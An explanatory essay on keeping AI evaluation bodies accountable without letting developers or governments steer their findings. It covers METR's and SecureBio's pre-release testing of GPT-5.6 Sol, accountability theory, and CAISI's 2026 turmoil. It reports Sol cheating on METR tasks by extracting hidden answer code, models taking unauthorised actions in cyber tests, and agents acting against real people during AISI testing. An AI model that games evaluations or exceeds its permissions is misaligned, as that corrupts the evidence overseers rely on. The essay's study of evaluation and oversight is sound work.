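# How Independent AI Evaluation Bodies Can Be Held Accountable Without Directing Their Findings

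## What AI evaluation bodies do and how findings can be steered

An AI evaluation body is a public institute or private organisation that tests AI systems, or the safety practices of the companies that develop them, and reports what it finds. Governments read its reports to learn which dangers are near, and developers read them before deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Without such bodies, the public would have only the companies' own results. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" in a keynote reported by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), agrees that outsiders can help confirm safety claims, though only "where appropriate".

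An evaluation body's remit, the subjects and powers that a law, charter or contract gives it, determines what it examines. Its findings are the conclusions it draws from its evidence, for instance that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Others decide what to do about them. A finding also does not certify that a system is safe. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science of evaluation as too young for evaluators to give that assurance.

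Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing center, test models with public money and can draw on secret information about threats. Their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Expert panels, such as the one the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, weigh evidence others have produced. Private evaluators, such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, test models mostly by agreement with the developers.

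### One model from agreement to publication

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026, after several outside bodies had tested it. Such testing begins with a contract, because outsiders cannot access an unreleased model without the company's consent. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. An evaluator may publish non-commercial research if OpenAI first reviews the text and approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator has produced by using them. Under these terms, an evaluator that discovers a danger before release may not tell anyone else without OpenAI's permission. The terms are less strict once the model is public. OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators, some of whom decline, and promises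 that no payment depends on the result.

To evaluate Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual barriers against dangerous requests. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI's replies to a questionnaire about risk. SecureBio, which measures biological dangers, ran its tests with OpenAI's content filters switched off.

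The evaluators then chose their tests. METR ran a set of software tasks and focused mainly on what the model could do rather than on its motives, because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophe for now. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes four sets of hard biology questions, three groups of multi-step tasks, and questioning of the model by hand. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance out of Sol but kept control of its methods. AISI looked for sabotage of safety research, and Apollo looked for scheming and deception.

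Time is short before a release, so AISI starts work before it receives the model. According to its 2024 account, it writes and approves the method, the scoring rules and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims to expect, in advance. Once it has the model, it first runs automated tests, which take a few days. A worrying result triggers one or two weeks of manual work, and a serious one can lead to several weeks with outside experts or trials with human participants.

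METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much judgement goes into a finding. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

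OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR's informal understanding was that the team would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and it reports that the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this to its readers and warned them not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

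Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, summarized METR's work and linked to the original. The summary keeps METR's verdict that the measurement was not robust but leaves out all three estimates. It also adds OpenAI's theory that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and greater persistence. The summary doesn't contradict METR, but someone who read only the card would learn little about how wide the uncertainty was.

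Other findings stay in confidential briefings. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) reports to the developer before release and aims to publish only "a select portion" of its results, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes full reports for a company's board, executives and in some cases regulators, with summarised or redacted versions for everyone else.

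### Who wants which answer

Developers have the most obvious stake in a finding. Companies write danger thresholds into their safety policies, and a finding that a model has crossed one commits them to spending time and money. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI said calls for safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised acts by the model itself. The company brought in stricter isolation, encryption of saved model versions and monitoring of tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's own investigation reached this finding despite the expense, so a company's interest in one result does not always determine what it finds. That interest is still a reason to trust a company's alarming results somewhat more than its reassuring ones.

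Investors in the developer would like a clean result and a quick release, while investors in a rival might prefer the opposite. A minister courting AI companies wants reassuring findings, but one who needs support for a new law can use alarming ones. Presentation can also slant findings, even when every word is true. When the UK government announced AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards and conceded in the same sentence that every system tested remained open to some form of bypass.

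### Where a finding can be steered

Directing a finding means changing it, suppressing it or punishing the evaluator for it because of its content. Many other decisions also affect an evaluator's results, but someone has to make them. Elected governments, for example, decide what to spend public money on. A rough test for direction is whether the overseer would have made the same choice if the result had been the opposite.

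| Point | Legitimate decision | Direction of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | A legislature funds tests for biological and cyber risks and leaves out job losses | A minister removes cyber risk from the remit because a damaging result is on its way |
| Models and tests | A ministry asks for tests of the most widely used models | A ministry demands an easier test after seeing a bad score |
| Access | A developer limits who may handle a sensitive model | A developer shuts out an evaluator over its last report |
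| Budget | Parliament cuts spending across many agencies | A funder makes the next grant depend on a milder conclusion |
| Staffing | A ministry requires security clearance and bars staff from owning developers' shares | A ministry moves the authors of an unwelcome report to other work |
| Drafting | A developer corrects a factual error or points out a trade secret | A developer or minister has a reported danger struck out |
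| Publication | An official withholds instructions that would help an attacker | An official withholds the fact that the model supplied them |
| Dismissal | A board removes the head for fraud or neglect | A minister removes the head for issuing a warning |

In real cases the two columns are harder to separate, since outsiders see the decision and seldom the reason for it.

The choice of test set-up can change a finding. Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and came close to a perfect score with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The UK AI Security Institute has likewise found that agents' measured capability changes when testers let them use more computing power. Either set-up can be defensible, depending on the question, but someone who picks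 between them after seeing the scores can steer the finding. A plan written in advance makes this visible. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, has evaluators register their plan and justify each departure from it, which helps others spot selective reporting.

Control over tests can also shape findings when nobody is seeking a particular answer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in three joint exercises by the international network and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but the lead institute ran them and scored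 the results with its own instruments. Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues say that those best placed to notice the scoring errors had the least control over the instruments, but they do not claim that this division of work caused the errors.

Where testing is voluntary, a developer's strongest means of influencing evaluators is its control over access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 17 unauthorised actions by the previous model, Mythos 5, during cyber tests. Security may explain the refusal, since only selected US organisations can use the new model, but AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction, and Ticong found no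 explanation for the change. No public evidence shows that Anthropic was reacting to the earlier finding, but an evaluator cannot rule this out and has to write its next report with that possibility in mind.

Funding can also steer findings, though more slowly. Philanthropists have paid for some private evaluation, but their support is unpredictable and insufficient, according to a proposal in Tech Policy Press that would have the leading developers pay into a common fund. OpenAI has promised that payment never depends on results, but this covers only the current contract, not who gets the next one. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and evaluation bodies, which would apply regardless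 of what an evaluation found.

On drafting, they would let companies correct factual errors without influencing conclusions. METR came nearer to that in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft a week ahead as a courtesy. They could, however, redact non-public details, and until they had approved the use of those details, they could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it. METR also acknowledged softer pressures. Because it needs good relations with the companies, it contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, though nobody ordered it to do either. METR (2026) still published its finding in May that Anthropic's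 February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

A publication duty legally obliges an evaluator to make its findings public. An evaluator that only has permission to publish may have to bargain over each report. The duty need not cover dangerous details. For example, SecureBio found that the railfree version of Sol could reliably get past a commercial tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and its public summary gives that result without naming the method. Similarly, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, makes maximum transparency the default.

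Removal protection limits who may dismiss the head of an evaluation body, and on what grounds. It affects every earlier stage, because a head who fears dismissal can soften a draft without being asked. The permitted grounds must still include misconduct and neglect.

### The evaluator that answers to nobody

Sealing an evaluator off at all eight points would create dangers too. Evaluators can be careless. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that in July 2026 agents it was testing took action against real people and organisations. OpenAI adds that AISI had not told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet. Developers can also capture an evaluator without bribing anyone, since people who depend on a company for access, and may hope to work there, have reasons to give it the benefit of the doubt. Expert testing that runs for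 weeks is also expensive, so somebody has to ask whether the results were worth the cost.

An evaluator can also be wrong. If METR had counted Sol's cheating as success, it would have published a figure more than twenty times higher, and readers could have objected only because METR explains its scoring rule. AISI sensibly keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate its tests, but the public therefore cannot check AISI's work as it can check METR's. Someone with access to the methods has to be able to question them and make AISI explain and justify what it did, without gaining the power to change the result.

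## How accountability differs from control

Accountability differs from control, though many people use the words interchangeably. Making an AI evaluation body answer for its work need not help anybody tell it what to find. Political scientists have separated the two, mostly with government agencies in mind. Much of their work applies to evaluators, but it needs some adjusting because an agency that grants permits makes decisions, whereas an evaluator makes claims about what is true.

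### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens broke this definition into seven elements, and a relationship must have all of them to count as accountability.

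| Element | How an AI evaluation body might meet it |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | A testing institute reports to a named parliamentary committee |
| An obligation | The head must appear when the committee calls |
| Explanation and justification | The head gives reasons for the choice of tests as well as describing them |
| Conduct as the subject | The account covers spending, methods and dealings with developers |
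| Questions | Members can ask why the institute dropped a test |
| Judgement | The committee publishes its opinion of the work |
| Possible consequences | The committee can praise the institute, reprimand it or press for reform |

Transparency alone does not amount to accountability. An institute that puts every report online has informed the public, but nobody has to study the reports, and the institute does not have to answer anyone who does. Openness matters mostly because it gives forums the information they need. Bovens mentions one case in which openness seems to have achieved more. School inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands publish their reports on individual schools, and head teachers increasingly feel that they must answer for the results in public, though there is little evidence that many parents act on the reports.

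Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions or whether reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strøm, who hold that without the possibility of a sanction an actor is only handing over information. The forum need not ever use the sanction. Bovens prefers the looser word "consequences", partly because forums also reward good work and partly because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequences. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot order a remedy, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency.

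Bovens's term "consequences" is too broad for evaluators because it includes a forum's power to veto, block or amend what the actor has decided. A minister could listen to an institute's reasons, then strike out a paragraph of its report, and the arrangement could still satisfy all seven elements of the definition. That may be tolerable for a planning decision, since somebody has to have the last word, but readers of an amended finding can no longer tell what the evaluator concluded. The definition helps establish whether an evaluator is accountable, but an evaluator can meet it in full and still have its findings dictated.

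Who sits in the forum also matters. Bovens distinguishes political forums (elected politicians), legal forums (courts), administrative forums (auditors and inspectors), professional forums (fellow professionals) and social forums (interest groups or the wider public). They apply different standards to the same conduct, which he calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor can check whether an AI institute spent its money properly without understanding its tests, but judging whether a scoring rule makes sense takes another specialist. Bovens also separates accountability for finances and procedures from accountability for the product. An evaluator's product is its findings, so questioning can most easily turn into pressure when it concerns the product.

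### Control before, during and after the work

By the 2000s, scholars of the European Union's specialised agencies, which deal with matters such as medicines and food safety, had reached an impasse over how to keep the agencies independent while also having somebody control them. Madalina Busuioc argued in *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009) that the impasse came from confusing control with accountability, and she divided control according to when it happens.

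Ex ante control happens before an agency starts work, when its founders write its mandate, decide how to choose its leaders and finance it, and specify how it will report. Ongoing control happens while the agency works, when a principal (the institution that delegated the task) steers or determines what it does. Ex post control happens after the agency has acted, through annual reports, hearings, audits, outside evaluations and, in the EU, the European Parliament's yearly discharge of the budget. Busuioc uses the word "accountability" only for ex post control.

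Busuioc argues that independence conflicts with ongoing control but not with accountability. Each intervention takes back some of the discretion that the mandate granted. A principal needs an account because it has handed over a decision, and if it kept making that decision itself, the agency would have little to explain.

| | Working accountability | Weak accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no ongoing control** | The agency is independent and answers for what it does | The agency is independent and can abuse its freedom |
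| **Strong ongoing control** | The agency is independent in law but follows its principal | The agency follows its principal, and nobody examines either of them properly |

Most of the academic debate had focused on agencies that are independent and unaccountable. Busuioc considers weak accountability less of a problem when the principal controls the agency, because the agency then has little discretion to misuse. For an evaluator, being controlled and unaccountable may be the worst of the four combinations, because readers will mistake its reports for independent evidence. Busuioc does recognize that principals can hide behind such an agency, and cites the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, who observed that politicians can shift blame onto an agency that people merely believe to be independent. She proposes making the principal answer for the control it exercises.

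She tested the framework in interviews with agency directors and members of their management boards. The European Commission usually has one vote on such a board. One board member said the Commission's representatives gave a warning when a proposal ran against policy in Brussels, and that it was then better to drop the proposal. Another said a board could decide whatever it liked, but the Commission would then ask how the board would pay for it. A director said the Commission in effect had a veto. At one powerful agency, the board adopted its work programme provisionally because the Commission had not yet given its opinion. When the opinion arrived, the agency wrote it into a new programme without another vote.

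The exceptions suggest that funding and voting rights matter. A board member from an agency where the Commission had no vote felt much freer than colleagues elsewhere, and the boards of some agencies funded by their own fees had outvoted the Commission. In another case, the management board of Europol, the EU's police agency, formally complained in 2003 that working groups of the Council, where national governments meet, kept asking Europol for work outside its approved programme.

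Busuioc's interviews are good evidence that a legally independent agency can still be informally steered in what it works on. They cannot show how common such steering is, because she quotes only a handful of people and presents the interviews as a check on whether her framework is plausible. They are weaker evidence about influence on findings, because the people quoted discuss programmes, projects and priorities, and none describes the Commission changing a scientific conclusion.

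Busuioc meant informal interference, but a written clause can have the same effect. An agreement made in advance gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could use that right only after METR had done the work and before the public had seen the result. A right to intervene at that point threatens a finding, whether the right is formal or informal.

Calling a body "independent" is uninformative unless we know whom it is independent of. In *'Independent, hence unaccountable'?* (2011), Scholten examined the institutional, personnel, financial and functional independence of agencies in the EU and the United States. American independent agencies have some protection from the president but much less from Congress, and the founding laws of EU agencies hardly ever specify whom the agency should be independent of. An AI evaluator could similarly be well protected from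 ministers but depend entirely on the developers whose models it tests. Scholten also rejects the idea that independence causes the accountability problems of the agencies she studied.

### Why some scholars treat accountability as control

Jonathan Koppell, another scholar of public administration, lists controllability as one of five dimensions of accountability, alongside transparency, liability, responsibility and responsiveness. Arthur Lupia goes further and defines an agent as accountable to a principal if the principal can control it. There is a good reason to include control, since most voters who elected a government to do something would not call the responsible agency accountable if it explained itself fully, accepted the criticism and carried on as before.

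Bovens replies that accountability is one form of control among several. Orders, laws and financial incentives also direct conduct, but they don't require anyone to explain or justify it. This distinction clarifies the terms but doesn't determine how much control an evaluator should be under. In a study of ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, Koppell himself warned that an organisation trying to be accountable in conflicting senses may end up pleasing nobody.

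Principal-agent theory makes accountability harder to separate from control. A principal, such as a legislature, delegates work to an agent that knows more about the work and has interests of its own. D. Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, whom Busuioc cites, list four ways for the principal to limit its losses: designing the contract, screening candidates, monitoring and reporting, and setting up other institutions as checks. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that even administrative procedure serves this purpose. Legislators who decide whom an agency must consult and what it must disclose give favoured constituents influence over its decisions and narrow its options without issuing an order.

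An agent that expects punishment will also adjust its behaviour beforehand, so ex post control affects work in progress and Busuioc's three periods overlap. Bovens accepts that actors anticipate a forum's criticism and change their policies to avoid it. A long record of non-interference therefore proves little, since the overseer may be powerless or the staff may have learnt what the overseer wants. Terry Moe, also writing in 1987, objected that theorists too readily took such non-interference as proof that Congress dominated the agencies, which also had to consider presidents, courts and organised interests. Busuioc adapts Moe's line about an agency that is under control although no one controls it.

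What evaluators expect to happen after publication can improve their work or spoil it. Staff who expect other specialists to examine their scoring rule will probably take more care over it. Staff who expect trouble over an alarming result may write a less alarming one. Both consequences come after publication, so accountability and control have to be distinguished by what triggers the consequence, not by when it occurs.

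The democratic objection is that elected officials should control unelected experts. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials and more or less independent bodies, and each answers to the one before. Bovens's democratic standard for an accountability arrangement is whether elected bodies can monitor officials and get them to change their behaviour to suit the elected bodies' preferences. An AI evaluator whose report delays an important product has a good deal of power, and voters cannot remove its staff. They may have political views, or gain money and status when AI looks dangerous. When the staff call a risk "unacceptable", they are also judging how much risk society should bear, which their technical training gives them no special right to decide.

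Much of that is correct. Elected politicians can write the mandate, decide how much risk is acceptable and choose what to do about a finding. But voters judge ministers partly by what these bodies report, so a minister who can edit the reports can hide failures from voters. Informal control can also override democratic decisions. Busuioc points out that when the Commission steers an agency beyond what the agency's founding law allows, it departs from rules that the Council and often the European Parliament adopted.

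### When checking harms the work

Accountability can do damage even when it does not interfere with findings. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that targets and reporting requirements were distorting professional work, because professionals served the people who checked on them at the expense of the people they were supposed to help. She wanted a more "intelligent" accountability, in which professionals give an account of their work to people with enough time and experience to assess it. The accounting scholar Michael Power had described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how organisations rearrange their work to make it easy to audit. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures outsiders but reveals little about quality.

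In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) derive four signs of overload from complaints of this kind: accountability takes up an extraordinary amount of a body's time, its forums apply contradictory criteria, their standards go far beyond good practice in comparable bodies, and the standards encourage people to pursue the measure at the expense of the goal. They also describe an "accountability trap", in which officials get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their jobs. Bovens and colleagues do not judge how often any of this happens, and they note that officials have an obvious interest in complaining.

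A small AI evaluator may have only a few weeks with a model before release, and outsiders can most easily count the tests it runs, the forms it completes and the deadlines it meets. If it is judged on those counts, it has a reason to run many routine tests and avoid the slow manual work that follows a worrying result. O'Neill's alternative is also difficult to apply, since the people with enough experience to assess AI evaluations often work for other evaluators or for the developers.

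### Judging the method or the result

A forum can judge how an evaluator reached its conclusion, whatever the conclusion was (process accountability), and whether the conclusion proved right (outcome accountability). Process accountability seems the natural choice for protecting findings, and psychologists have studied whether it also leads to better judgement.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on how accountability affects people's judgements and choices. It finds that accountability can weaken a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on the conditions. As one benefit, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountable people gave better calibrated probabilities. Someone is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70%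 likely happen.

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists studies in which people who had to justify their procedures searched more thoroughly for information, made better calibrated estimates and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects. Psychologists suggest that people become anxious and rigid when they are under pressure to be right with no guidance on how, and can think more freely when they know that a defensible method will protect them.

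Patil and colleagues find two weaknesses in these experiments. Participants in the process groups usually did not know which procedures their judges preferred, so they looked for reasoning that almost anyone would accept. Most real organisations have rules and approved practices, and an employee can comply with them even when they are bad. The process groups may also have felt more respected, because experimenters typically told them they would be interviewed about their reasoning, while some outcome groups only received a bonus for good answers.

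One influential result has failed to replicate. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that holding people accountable for how they decided made them less likely to keep investing in a losing course of action, while holding them accountable for the outcome tended to make them more likely to. Two later experiments followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, the second with a stronger manipulation and a larger sample, and neither found any effect of accountability.

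The advantage of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several cues. According to Patil and colleagues' summary, outcome accountability worsened performance on simple tasks that called for analysis and improved it on tasks that called for more holistic judgement.

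*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments with a reported 1,080 participants. Overall, performance was 0.09 standard deviations better under outcome accountability than under process accountability, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.21). On the six tasks it classed as complex, performance was better under outcome accountability by 0.48 standard deviations (0.33 to 0.62). On the three simple tasks, it was better under process accountability by 0.96 (0.72 to 1.20).

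These figures are only weak evidence against judging evaluators on process alone, even though testing a frontier AI model is certainly complex. The results varied enormously between experiments, and almost all of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (I² = 96%). I² was still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones. Most participants were students. The two raters who decided which tasks were complex classed thinking up ideas for a new product as simple. The published table of studies also seems to contain a mistake, where one experiment has exactly the same group sizes as another and the total comes to 1,362 participants.

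The largest experiment in the pool is closer to an evaluator's work. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament in which 1,850 people spent ten months estimating the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their forecasting process, or both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful other forecasters found the person's written reasoning.

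The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.28, those of the mixed group 0.30 and those of the process group 0.33. The difference between the outcome and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small. Forecasters who were not held accountable for anything scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them separately, so that comparison is less reliable.

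The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]. Its slope with respect to q is 4(q − p), so the expected score is best (lowest) when q equals p. A forecaster who makes the number more alarming or more soothing than they believe it to be should therefore expect a worse score. This kind of outcome accountability does not dictate what the forecaster finds.

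AI evaluators seldom have the conditions that made it work. The tournament had 137 questions that events settled within months, whereas an evaluator might issue a few major findings a year. If a developer responds to a warning by adding safeguards, the danger may never appear, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, as politicians blame them for false alarms and then for missed threats. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this "accountability ping-pong" and proposes that politicians of both parties agree on transparent measures of accuracy, which could reassure each side that nobody had slanted the estimates for the other.

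Two experiments suggest that accountability can shift people's judgements towards the result their audience appears to favour, though neither involved safety testing. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real staff from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them towards information acceptable to the people they answered to. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, an experiment on screening job applicants, both "identity-blind" and "identity-conscious" accountability prevented discrimination against women and African-American applicants. The identity-conscious version, a form of outcome accountability, also produced a bias against white men, and participants under it felt slightly less trusted than people who were accountable to nobody (4.76 against 5.06).

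### How a penalty changes a warning

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to warn about a model that it believes has a probability p of being dangerous. Missing a real danger carries a penalty of 9, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − p for warning and 9p for staying silent. The evaluator warns when 1 − p is less than 9p, that is, when p exceeds 0.1.

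Now an overseer imposes a penalty of 3 for any warning. The expected loss from warning rises to 4 − p, so the evaluator warns only when p exceeds 0.4. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, it stays silent, because the expected loss is 3.7 from warning and 2.7 from silence. Without the penalty, the expected loss from warning would have been 0.7, and it would have warned. The penalty changes what the evaluator reports even though nobody edits the report and the evaluator may never incur the penalty. An uncertain penalty can have the same effect, since a 30% chance of losing 10 is equivalent to a certain loss of 3 in this calculation.

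A penalty for poor documentation leaves the threshold at 0.1 if it applies whatever the finding, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. It gives the evaluator a reason to keep better records but no new reason to warn more or less often.

| Rule | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence | The evaluator warns when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 − p | 9p | 0.1 |
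| 3 for any warning | 4 − p | 9p | 0.4 |
| d for poor documentation, whatever the finding | 1 − p + d | 9p + d | 0.1 |
| 3 for any mistake, whether a false alarm or a missed danger | 4(1 − p) | 12p | 0.25 |
| 6 for poor documentation, checked after half of all warnings and never after silence | 4 − p | 9p | 0.4 |

Adding the same penalty of 3 to either kind of mistake raises the threshold to 0.25, even though it looks fair, because a missed danger then counts three times as much as a false alarm instead of nine times. Outcome accountability can thus change findings even when the overseer has no preferred answer. The evaluator could avoid this by publishing p itself and leaving the decision about when to act to somebody with a mandate to weigh the harms of each mistake. That would also answer part of the democratic objection.

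The simple example omits selective enforcement. If the overseer applies the same neutral record-keeping rule but checks documentation only after warnings, an evaluator with poor records faces an expected penalty of 3 for warning and none for silence, exactly as if the overseer had penalised warnings openly. A neutral rule can also be lopsided without bad faith, for instance if supporting a warning takes far more paperwork than reporting that nothing turned up.

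The example also assumes that p is fixed and honestly estimated. A nervous evaluator might convince itself that p is lower, avoid the test that would raise it, or word the warning so mildly that nobody notices it. And if p is wrong because the tests were bad, protecting the threshold doesn't help, so somebody still has to examine the methods.

### A test for overseers' powers

An overseer can direct an evaluation body's findings if it has the power to change a finding before release or to punish the body for a finding's content. This is true even if the overseer has never used that power, because staff respond to unused powers too.

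A right to edit a report or delay it indefinitely fails the first part of the test. Powers over jobs, money and access to models fail the second part if the overseer can use them in response to an unwelcome finding. Summoning the evaluation body's head to explain a method passes both parts. So does publishing a hostile review or declining to act on a finding, as long as the original report stays on the record.

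It is seldom clear whether an overseer is using its power over budgets and reappointments to hold an evaluator accountable or to control its findings, because the overseer can hide its real reason. The judgment then depends on who would have to agree to a budget cut or a refusal to reappoint, whether the law limits the grounds for it, whether the decision would be public, and what happened to earlier evaluators after they published something unwelcome.

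An evaluator that answers to nobody passes the test because no overseer has any power over it, so the test only makes sense alongside Bovens's seven elements. In a well-designed arrangement, a forum can demand reasons and impose consequences for careless or dishonest work, and it would have to impose the same consequences if the work had reached the opposite conclusion.

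## The US government's AI testing center

Congress has never defined in law the duties of CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. The White House and the Commerce Department can therefore dismiss the center's head, stop it from publishing and change its duties without anyone else's agreement. Press reports from 2026 describe both a dismissal and an order to stop publishing.

The center opened under President Joe Biden in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, look for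 foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and resist foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick changed the center's remit openly and for future work, as a new administration is entitled to do.

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including part of a one-off loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. American developers submit models to CAISI by voluntary agreement, and neither the developers nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings.

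### April to November 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April and lost the job four days later. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that he lost it after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in dispute with the company, which it had designated a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

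Burns is very unlikely to have lost his job over a finding, since he had no time to produce one. There was also a reasonable objection to appointing him, because a director who used to work for a developer may favour it when testing its models. A cooling-off rule would have excluded him before anyone offered him the post, along with recent employees of OpenAI and Google. Without such a rule, later directors learnt only that the White House could end their appointment within a week without having to explain why.

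Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer found no explanation for this either.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

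A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The Journal's unnamed sources, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction and linked it to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

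Transformer and two members of Congress later repeated the claim. The legislators cited the Journal's story, so their letters add little independent support.

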